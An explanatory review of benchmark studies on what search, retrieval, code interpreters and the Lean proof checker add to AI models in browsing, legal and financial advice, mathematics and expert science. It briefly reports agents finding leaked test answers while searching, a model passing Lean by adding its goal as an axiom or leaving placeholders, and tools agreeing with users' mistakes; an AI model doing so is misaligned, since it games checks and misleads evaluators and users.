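To test searching with much less help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from sources such as databases of films, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and the researchers left out widely reported events. Answering one question means identifying a program with a security flaw from clues about its name and its Canadian developer. Reviewers discarded a question if they could replace all its recent evidence with older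 pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

Without search, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp with the same harness. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | BrowseComp, with search | LiveBrowseComp, with search | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
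| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

DeepSeek V3.2 came last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The new questions do not seem to be harder, because people using only web search solved 31 percent of them and 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions. Scores most likely dropped because the models got less help from memory, although an agent's tools may also have more trouble than a person's browser with new and obscure pages. The scores would probably be higher in a better harness, since this one did not summarise earlier work when the context filled up. Steel.dev lists 82.7 percent for GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp in OpenAI's own test, about 11 points higher than in this one.

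The gain from search fell less than the scores did between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 on BrowseComp and at least 26 points on LiveBrowseComp, because the model could answer almost nothing there without it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gain was 49.4 points on BrowseComp and at least 36 on LiveBrowseComp. These comparisons are rough because the BrowseComp gains are based on whether any of four attempts succeeded, while the LiveBrowseComp scores are averages over four attempts.

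Subtracting the no-search score removes the questions a model can answer from memory, but not the help that partial memories give to search. Suppose a model can recall four possible answers to each question, one of them correct, but can only guess among them. Without search, it scores 25%. With search, it can check all four and score 100%. Search adds 75 points here, but it might add far less on questions about last month's events, for which the model has no candidates to check. A gain measured on BrowseComp may therefore be a fair estimate for older facts and too high for new ones.

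### When a search returns the test's own answers

A search tool may also find a copy of the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of this problem:

- **Metadata:** the search results include links to sites that host or name the test. Wang and colleagues detect these by matching web addresses against a list of patterns.
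- **Question context:** a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer. The measure is the longest run of text that the page shares with the question, divided by the question's length.
- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether this is so. On one test, people agreed with every case it flagged, but it missed about one case in six.

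The study used six sets of medical questions, not BrowseComp, and mainly tested an open search agent called Tongyi DeepResearch. The agent's accuracy rose consistently only when it found explicit answers. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, its current answer was right 8 percent of the time before it found a page with the answer and 90 percent of the time just afterwards. When it found only metadata, its accuracy was higher than average on some sets and lower on others.

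Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percent. The estimate is based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. It seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8 percent) and its score on the 77 that showed no contamination (20.8 percent). But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may mean that the 77 questions were harder.

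Leaked answers can be common without explaining much of the gain from search. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its score fell from 87.3 percent to about 85 when those questions were excluded, and to 72.5 when web search was turned off. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answers to 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99 percent with web search and 97 without, so the leaks can have added very little.

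Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 were also small. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the company flagged 11 answers drawn from test materials in a multi-agent run. When it reran those questions without the leaks, the model still answered 8 correctly, so the corrected score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic also marked three more such answers wrong in its best single-agent result, lowering that score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

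If a model finds the test's answers while searching, the tool looks more useful than it is, because only the with-tools score rises. If the model saw the answers in training, search usually looks less useful than it is, because the no-tools score is higher and search has less left to add. A fixed document collection such as BrowseComp-Plus keeps copies of the test out of the search results but cannot remove answers the model learned in training. New questions avoid both problems at first, but LiveBrowseComp's questions are already online, where later models may find them or train on them.

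## Legal and financial advice: sources found, judgement still needed

Unlike BrowseComp questions, legal and financial questions often have no single short answer that is quick to check. A shopkeeper who wants to get out of a lease might find dozens of court decisions about similar leases, some from other states, some since overruled, and none with quite the same facts. A search engine can find the decisions, but someone still has to judge which ones apply and what they mean for this lease.

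Legal publishers sell tools that combine a language model with retrieval from their own databases, and some have advertised them as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools in the spring of 2024 and, for comparison, GPT-4 with no retrieval. Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search court decisions, statutes and regulations. The third, Ask Practical Law AI from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, searches only guides that the company's own lawyers wrote.

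### Invented cases and misused ones

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is false or cites a source that does not support it. Many people use the word more narrowly, to mean citing a case that does not exist. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. An accurate answer would be yes, with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right. Answering no is a hallucination, and so is answering yes but citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A refusal, or a correct answer with no source, counts as incomplete.

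The test had 202 questions. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Magesh and colleagues registered the questions in advance so they could not later choose questions the tools failed, and they graded every answer by hand.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
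|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI hallucinated 60 percent less often than GPT-4, and Westlaw's tool 23 percent less often. These figures do not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the companies publish little about the models inside their tools. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, but perhaps not the same version. The prompt also told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it guess more often.

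Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, 46 percent contained hallucinations, compared with 44 percent for Westlaw's tool and 21 percent for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so they had more chances to contain a mistake. If errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, cutting Westlaw's answers to 219 words would lower its error rate from 33 to about 22 percent. On that rough assumption, length explains about two thirds of the difference between the two tools.

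### The right case with the wrong holding

One of Westlaw's answers cited *Doo v. Packwood*, a 1968 California case about a building sold on the condition that nobody run a grocery store in it. According to the answer, the court found the ban potentially unfair and unenforceable. But the appeal court had reversed the trial court's finding that the ban was unenforceable. The tool may have taken the trial court's view from the appeal court's account of it. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and concerned such bans would have missed the error.

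To find out why the tools hallucinated, Magesh and colleagues compared the tools' answers with the lists of documents the tools had retrieved. The table shows how often each cause contributed, and some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
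| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The researchers could not see which passages the tools had given the model, so these shares are approximate. But Westlaw's tool often found documents that looked relevant and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. A better search engine would probably have prevented only a minority of its hallucinations.

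Some retrieval failures were also failures of judgement. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was actually about negligence, which the tool needed to identify before searching.

A source can also be genuine and relevant but no longer valid. Lexis+ AI described a rule that let police search a car for identity documents as current law, and cited the decision that had overturned it. A passage's similarity to the question does not show whether a later court has overruled the law it describes.

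### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company then objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, since Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters soon granted access, and the researchers added Westlaw's tool (LawNext, 2024). Westlaw's tool hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two. Magesh and colleagues also rechecked every answer they had marked as a hallucination, and the results hardly changed.

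Thomson Reuters next objected that the study included types of question its tool rarely or never sees, and said that its own tests, based on how customers use the tool, showed an accuracy of about 90 percent. This may well be true. Magesh and colleagues meant their questions to be challenging and do not present their figures as error rates for everyday use. But unusual questions cannot explain all the errors. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which are probably among the least common in practice, and they still hallucinated often on general research questions.

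LexisNexis replied that it promises real citations, not perfect answers. A citation like the one to *Doo v. Packwood* would be consistent with that promise, since the case exists. The dispute is therefore partly about what lawyers need from a citation. For most legal work, what the court decided matters at least as much as whether the case exists.

### Newer tools against lawyers

The 2024 results are now old, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests. *VLAIR* (2025), a more recent study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, used 200 US legal research questions to compare three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

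The specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80 percent for accuracy, but the specialist tools scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. Access to a legal database therefore seems to have improved the citations more than the answers. Vals AI did not test ChatGPT with search turned off, so the effect of search itself is unknown.

The lawyers scored lower overall, at 69 percent against 74 to 78 percent for the AI products, partly because their shorter answers left out points the graders were looking for. They did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributes this to the need to understand context, compare several states' laws or judge how to combine the sources.

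The test may have understated the importance of judgement, because the questions specified where to search, for example in federal case law. Deciding where to search had caused many of the errors in 2024. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that none of the market leaders took part, so the results do not show whether Lexis and Westlaw have improved. In April 2026 a US appeals court criticised a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief does not show how often such errors occur, but they are the same kind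 as those from 2024.

Checking citations automatically is also difficult. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. An agent based on GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0 percent. These figures imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false. All the models had trouble with subtle errors, and even the best agents could not read some sources because commercial databases restrict access.

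### Law students with and without AI

A tool that makes mistakes may still help someone who can spot them. Schwarcz and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client or drafting a contract. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons at length but had no legal database) and two with Vincent, a legal tool built on retrieval.

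Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work, and LawNext (2025) reports that they also made the students more efficient. Using o1-preview introduced some hallucinations, but students who used Vincent produced about as many as those without AI.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, tested GPT-4 without retrieval and found that it made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In the later trial, o1-preview also improved quality without retrieval, so retrieval alone cannot explain that trial's better results. The difference in hallucinations between Vincent and o1-preview fits the idea that retrieval keeps a model closer to real sources, although the two differ in other ways as well.

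These trials measure what a person can do with a tool, not what a tool adds to a fixed model. A student can ignore a bad suggestion or look up a doubtful case, which supplies some of the judgement that the model lacks. The benefit may be growing as models improve. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a more recent trial with about 100 students, in which AI raised performance by nearly 60 percent.

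### Search on and off in PRBench

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested models with and without search and with no person to correct them. The team, from the company Scale AI, had 182 legal and financial professionals write 1,100 tasks based on their own work or their clients' questions. For each task, the professionals also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer and gave each one a weight between −10 and 10. The score for an answer is

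score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

Faults have negative weights. If a task has positive criteria worth 10, 10 and 5 and a fault worth −5, an answer that meets the first criterion and contains the fault scores (10 − 5) ÷ 25 = 0.2.

One task asks how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without having to sell assets. The ratio divides the bank's easily sold assets by the cash it would expect to lose over 30 days of stress. An answer earns 10 points for stating the formula, 10 for giving at least three numerical warning signs that should trigger action, and 7 for using the bank's agreed sources of borrowing in the right order. A search can easily find the formula, but a strong model probably knows it already. Choosing the warning signs and the order of borrowing takes more judgement.

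Akyürek and colleagues compared five models with search on and off on the hardest 250 legal and 300 finance tasks. They also tested three of them with both search and a code interpreter.

| Tasks | Model | No tools | Search | Change with search | Search and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Grok 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.374 | +0.049 | 0.377 |
| Legal | o3 | 0.352 | 0.398 | +0.046 | 0.400 |
| Legal | GPT-5 | 0.377 | 0.383 | +0.006 | 0.383 |
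| Legal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.294 | 0.281 | −0.013 | – |
| Legal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.297 | 0.255 | −0.042 | – |
| Finance | Grok 4 Fast | 0.314 | 0.333 | +0.019 | 0.325 |
| Finance | o3 | 0.336 | 0.347 | +0.011 | 0.342 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 0.394 | 0.382 | −0.012 | 0.381 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.323 | 0.290 | −0.033 | – |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.266 | 0.207 | −0.059 | – |

On average, search raised the five models' legal scores by about 0.01 and lowered their finance scores by about 0.015. Even the largest gain, Grok's on legal tasks, closed only 7 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Akyürek and colleagues do not report how well a professional would do on the same tasks, so a perfect score may not be achievable.

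The code interpreter made almost no difference. Akyürek and colleagues name Grok on finance tasks as the one case in which adding it improved on search alone, but by their own figures Grok scored lower with both tools (0.325) than with search alone (0.333), though higher than with no tools (0.314). The interpreter may have helped little because the professionals wrote the tasks to be solvable by reasoning alone.

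### Why search lowered some scores

Akyürek and colleagues say that the models whose scores fell relied too much on outside sources instead of giving a cohesive answer. This is plausible, because a model that has just read several web pages may summarise them when the client needs a recommendation. Even in simpler tasks, retrieved passages that conflict or do not settle a question can mislead a model. But Akyürek and colleagues do not report how often models relied too much on sources, or why o3 and Grok largely avoided it.

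Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because each setting had only one run. If a model's score on a single task typically varies by 0.25 between runs, its average over 250 tasks would vary by about 0.25 ÷ √250, or 0.016. On that assumption, the gains for o3 and Grok on legal tasks and both of Gemini's losses are probably real, while changes of about 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

Another language model, o4-mini, graded the answers. In a check on 101 tasks, its grades agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts' grades agreed with each other, so it seems able to grade whether an answer meets a criterion. But it grades answers only on what the criteria mention. If search replaced an invented case with a real one, the score would not rise unless a criterion covered that case. PRBench may therefore miss some of the benefit that retrieval brought in the tests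 of legal tools.

Criteria written in advance may also miss part of what makes advice good. *JudgmentBench* (2026) suggests that experienced lawyers recognise analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgement when they see them but find them hard to list beforehand. In its tests, experts' choices between pairs of answers matched the intended order of quality more reliably than scores against a list did. The fault may lie in these particular lists, so the result does not show that all grading against lists fails.

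PRBench supports the limited conclusion that access to more information does not reliably improve a model's advice on difficult professional questions. It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap is due to poor judgement. PRBench has separate criteria for stating the law correctly and for applying it to the facts, but Akyürek and colleagues report the effect of search only on the total score. Search could have made models better at stating the law but worse at applying it.

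A more direct test would give each model sources an expert had chosen for the task, much as Chen and colleagues did in BrowseComp-Plus. Any remaining errors would then have to come from how the model used the sources. The models in PRBench also date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of what they find. Evidence on this is still scarce for law. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) notes that the reliability of legal agents that use tools over many steps remains largely unmeasured.

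## Mathematical proof: right answers, missing arguments

Legal and financial advice is hard to grade because experts can disagree about what makes it good. A mathematical proof has a stricter standard, since each step must follow from the earlier ones. But most mathematics tests check only the final answer, which a model with a Python interpreter can often find without proving it.

### Checking cases and proving the rest

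One competition problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that splits into three pairs, with the product of one pair plus the product of another equal to the product of the third. If n is the smallest of the six numbers, a short program can try every split:

```
from itertools import permutations

for n in range(1, 1001):
    for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6)):
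        if a*b + c*d == e*f:
            print(n)
            break
```

The program prints 1, 2 and 6. The set from 6 to 11 works because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The search covers every split for the first thousand values of n, but it proves nothing about larger values.

Ruling out the larger numbers takes an argument. No pair can have a product greater than (n + 4)(n + 5), which is n² + 9n + 20. However the numbers are split, the other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), which is 2n² + 6n + 2. The difference between the two expressions is

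n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3)

This is positive whenever n is greater than 6, so the sum is too large for all such n. Only the first six values of n need checking, and the program has checked them.

*From Proof to Program* includes a solution to this problem by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an interpreter. The model found all three sets but gave no bound, and wrote only that its search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". Earlier in the solution, it had derived the equation n² − 3n − 18 = 0 and used it to find n = 6. It was then one step from a proof, but it ran a search instead.

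In another problem, a piece moves like a chess king on a 7-by-7 board but never straight up or down. It starts in a corner, and the question is how many squares it can visit without repeating one. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 43. To show that no path could be longer, it mentioned a "sharper" count but never carried it out. The missing argument is that every move changes the column by one, so the piece alternates between odd-numbered columns, which have 28 squares, and even-numbered ones, which have 21. Since it starts in an odd-numbered column, it can visit at most 21 squares in even-numbered columns and 22 in odd-numbered ones, for a total of 43.

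### Seven models with and without an interpreter

*From Proof to Program* calls this pattern tool-induced myopia. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-5 pick out 1,679 competition problems for which Python would help but not be enough. They used 1,000 of these to test seven models with and without an interpreter, and kept the rest for training.

They used four measures, and applied the last three only to solutions with the right final answer:

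- Accuracy is the percentage of final answers that are correct.
- The miss rate is the percentage of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution leaves out.
- The win rate shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred a model's solution with the interpreter to the same model's solution without it. The judge scored both for errors of logic, unjustified assumptions, wrong strategies, and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic.
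- Step accuracy comes from a small model, trained on about 800,000 graded steps, that scores a solution one step at a time.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage without the interpreter and then with it. A win rate below 50 means the judge more often preferred the solution without the interpreter.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate with interpreter | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
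| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
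| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

The interpreter raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, but most of the gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained 1.3 points on average. With the interpreter, every model left out more of the reference steps, and five of the seven lost more comparisons than they won. Errors shifted from arithmetic to logic, as noted earlier, and wrong strategies became more common in nearly every model. The researchers conclude that models use their code's output as a substitute for reasoning.

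### Does code weaken the reasoning?

The results only partly support this conclusion. The two models that gained the most in accuracy, Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, also won more comparisons with the interpreter than without it. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8 percent of the problems, so heavy use of code does not always make the judge less likely to prefer a solution. But its step accuracy fell by 20 points, so its reasoning got better by one measure and worse by the other.

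The researchers also found that the solutions with the interpreter compared worse as the number of tool calls rose. Difficulty may explain part of this trend, because harder problems probably need more calls and are also harder to explain in full. Difficulty could also distort the miss rate. A model with an interpreter solves some problems that it could not solve before. If these count towards its miss rate, the rate could rise without any change in how the model reasons.

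A solution can also miss reference steps because it uses a different valid method. Even without the interpreter, the models left out nearly half of the reference steps when they got the right answer. Some models, including o4-mini and GPT-5, produce hidden reasoning before they answer, so a step missing from the written solution may still appear there.

The step scores are the least convincing of the four measures. Without the interpreter, GPT-4.1-mini got 93.0 percent and the much stronger GPT-5 only 57.5. The researchers note that models that score steps have trouble with long and complex solutions.

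GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Newer models still make many mistakes when they grade proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) examined this with AI-assisted solutions to research problems in number theory. Three models graded each proof as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and agreed with the experts 66.2 percent of the time. GPT-5's task, choosing the better of two solutions to a competition problem, may be easier. If its errors were random, they would pull the win rate towards 50 percent and hide a real difference. But if it tends to mark solutions down for phrases such as "a numerical check shows", whether or not the check was adequate, it could make a difference appear where none exists.

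The researchers also read 70 solutions, ten from each model. They chose the most suspicious ones, which had a right answer, a lost comparison, an error flagged by the step scorer and a high miss rate. They found the pattern in 38 of them (54.3 percent). The behaviour is real, but a sample chosen this way is weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary solutions. The researchers did not find the pattern in the other 32, although all the automatic measures had indicated a problem.

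Whether missing steps are a fault also depends on what the user asked for. Many competition problems require only a number. A model that searches up to a generous limit and reports the result has met that requirement, provided it does not claim to have proved more. A search can even be a complete proof, if there are finitely many cases and a correct program tests them all. But Gemini's solution to the problem about six integers would have failed if the problem had required a proof.

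### Prompting and retraining

The researchers tried two ways of getting GPT-4.1 to explain more without taking away the interpreter. One was to add a sentence to the prompt telling it to treat code and its results only as helpful hints. Accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent, and the miss rate barely changed. GPT-5 preferred the new solutions to the model's earlier ones 52.7 percent of the time. If the added sentence had made no difference, that figure would be about 50 percent, and with only about 250 correct solutions to compare, a gap of 2.7 points could easily be chance. The paper presents the result as a rise from 45.6 percent, but that number comes from a comparison with GPT-4.1 without tools.

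Retraining worked better. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions that reached the same answer, one with fuller reasoning and one rewritten to rely on the output of its code. The judge then preferred the retrained model's solutions 58.2 percent of the time, and the miss rate fell from 49.9 to 46.6 percent. Accuracy barely changed, at 27.6 percent, and step accuracy fell slightly. The interpreter did not change, so any improvement in the explanations came from the new weights.

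### Lean, a tool that checks the argument

A Python interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, whether or not the result proves anything. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The bound missing from Gemini's solution could look like this in Lean:

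```
theorem bound (n : ℤ) (h : 6 < n) :
    (n+4)*(n+5) < n*(n+3) + (n+1)*(n+2) := by
  nlinarith
```

The first two lines state that for any integer n greater than 6, the largest possible product is less than the smallest possible sum of the other two. The last line has Lean search for a proof using a standard method for inequalities, and the kernel checks any proof it finds. If the 6 were changed to a 5, the proof would fail, because n could then be 6, which makes both sides equal 110. Lean also would not accept a thousand checked examples as a proof for every n.

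Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2025), in *Ax-Prover*, gave Lean to Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, without training it further. The model works in a loop:

1. It writes a plan for the proof in ordinary language.
2. It turns each step of the plan into a Lean statement, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go.
3. It replaces a placeholder with an attempted proof and has Lean compile the file.
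4. Lean returns any errors, and the model can also look up what is left to prove. It then revises the attempt or moves on to the next step.

On 100 of the hardest problems, the model averaged about 100 tool calls per problem, including 37 edits and 31 checks for errors. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved on three sets.

| Problems | No tools | With Lean | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
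| Competition mathematics | 5 | 51 | 48% |
| Abstract algebra | 8 | 64 | 61% |
| Quantum theory | 40 | 96 | 93% |

These gains are much larger than the ones from Python, but the comparison is uneven. Without tools, Claude had one attempt to write the whole proof, whereas with Lean the harness could call it up to 200 times.

Extra attempts alone probably explain little of the gain. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, tested several models on 100 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. With 20 separate attempts at each problem and no feedback, the models proved only about 5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 improved most when it was shown Lean's error messages after each failure, so that it could repair its last attempt. Keeping notes on earlier attempts helped less, and search tools helped least. With all three and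 a larger allowance for reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 54.7 percent of a larger set of Putnam problems. It could also search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find, so the result may reflect its ability to write proofs in Lean more than its ability to discover them.

Graduate-level mathematics remained hard for the same model even with Lean. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models Lean, a search tool and up to 40 turns for each of 200 problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5 percent. Some models wasted turns searching Lean's library for theorems that did not exist.

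### Where the argument comes from

A model that scores low without Lean may still be able to do the mathematics, because a sound proof fails if it uses the wrong name for a theorem or outdated syntax. Requena and colleagues found that 56 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors came from loading library files incorrectly. So some of the help a model gets from Lean is with writing Lean code, which it would not need if it could write its proof in ordinary language.

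Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Numina-Lean-Agent* on where the mathematical ideas come from. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, without internet access. With Lean and library search, it proved four. It proved 11 when it could also call on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote proofs in ordinary language and revised them until a second copy of Gemini had accepted the same proof three times.

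The last problem needed a separate agent to work on one key step, with a hint from GPT-5.2, and took 34 hours. None of the models' weights changed, so the additions to the harness tripled the number of problems solved. Some of that gain may come from more computing. But Claude had not proved eight of the problems with Lean's error messages alone, which can show where a proof breaks down but leave the model to find one that works.

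Criticism in ordinary language can help models complete proofs. On one problem, Gemini revised its proofs in response to criticism, and Claude completed the Lean proof after five rounds. When Gemini wrote a new proof each round, the Lean proof was still incomplete after ten.

### What the checker guarantees

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But a file can compile without a complete proof, because the placeholder "sorry" lets Lean accept a step that hasn't been proved. A model could also add the statement it has to prove as a new axiom. *FLARE* (2026) describes a tool that checks for both. The guarantee also depends on Lean's kernel, and Lean (2026) reports that its developers fixed a bug in July 2026 that could make the kernel accept a false theorem.

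Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had GPT-5.2 translate 227 textbook statements into Lean, without proving them. Feedback from Lean raised the share that compiled from 24 to 89 percent, but the share that two model judges accepted as faithful to the original rose only from 20 to 56 percent. The number that compiled but failed the judges' test therefore grew from 9 to 76. In a version of the experiment with more tools, people reviewed all 67 such failures and confirmed 54.

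One of the statements was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looked right but left out the original's unstated assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's library gives matrices without an inverse an "inverse" of zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition of the translated statement but does not contain the identity.

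A false statement like this one has no proof, so trying to prove it may reveal the mistake. This happened in Breen and colleagues' tests, where another model had translated most of the competition problems and Claude's output flagged some as nonsensical. A translation that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same 227 statements in a single attempt without tools, and 94 to 96 percent of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that this kind of review misses about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2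 had accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

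## Expert science questions: Humanity's Last Exam and research physics

Most scientific questions have no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies proofs. A grader compares the model's final answer with an answer key, so errors in the key make measurements of what tools add less accurate. This matters a great deal for two well-known tests of expert knowledge, one covering many subjects and the other only physics.

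Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is the broader of the two. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). About 41 percent of the questions are in mathematics and 9 percent in physics. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports, and another requires translating an inscription from a Roman tombstone. Each question has a short answer that is easy to verify but should not turn up in a quick web search.

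A question went to expert reviewers only if leading models of the time failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers and organisers then chose the final set. GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent on it and GPT-5 scored 25.3 percent.

### A shrinking gain from tools

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives scores with and without tools for five models. With tools, Claude models could search the web, open pages and run code. To limit how often models could find the answers online, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from such a source. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from their own developers, who may have tested them differently. The software company Vellum lists three more pairs of scores from Anthropic's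 announcement of Claude Fable 5.1.

The table puts the models in order of their no-tools scores. The last column takes a perfect score as the ceiling.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16% |
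| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13% |
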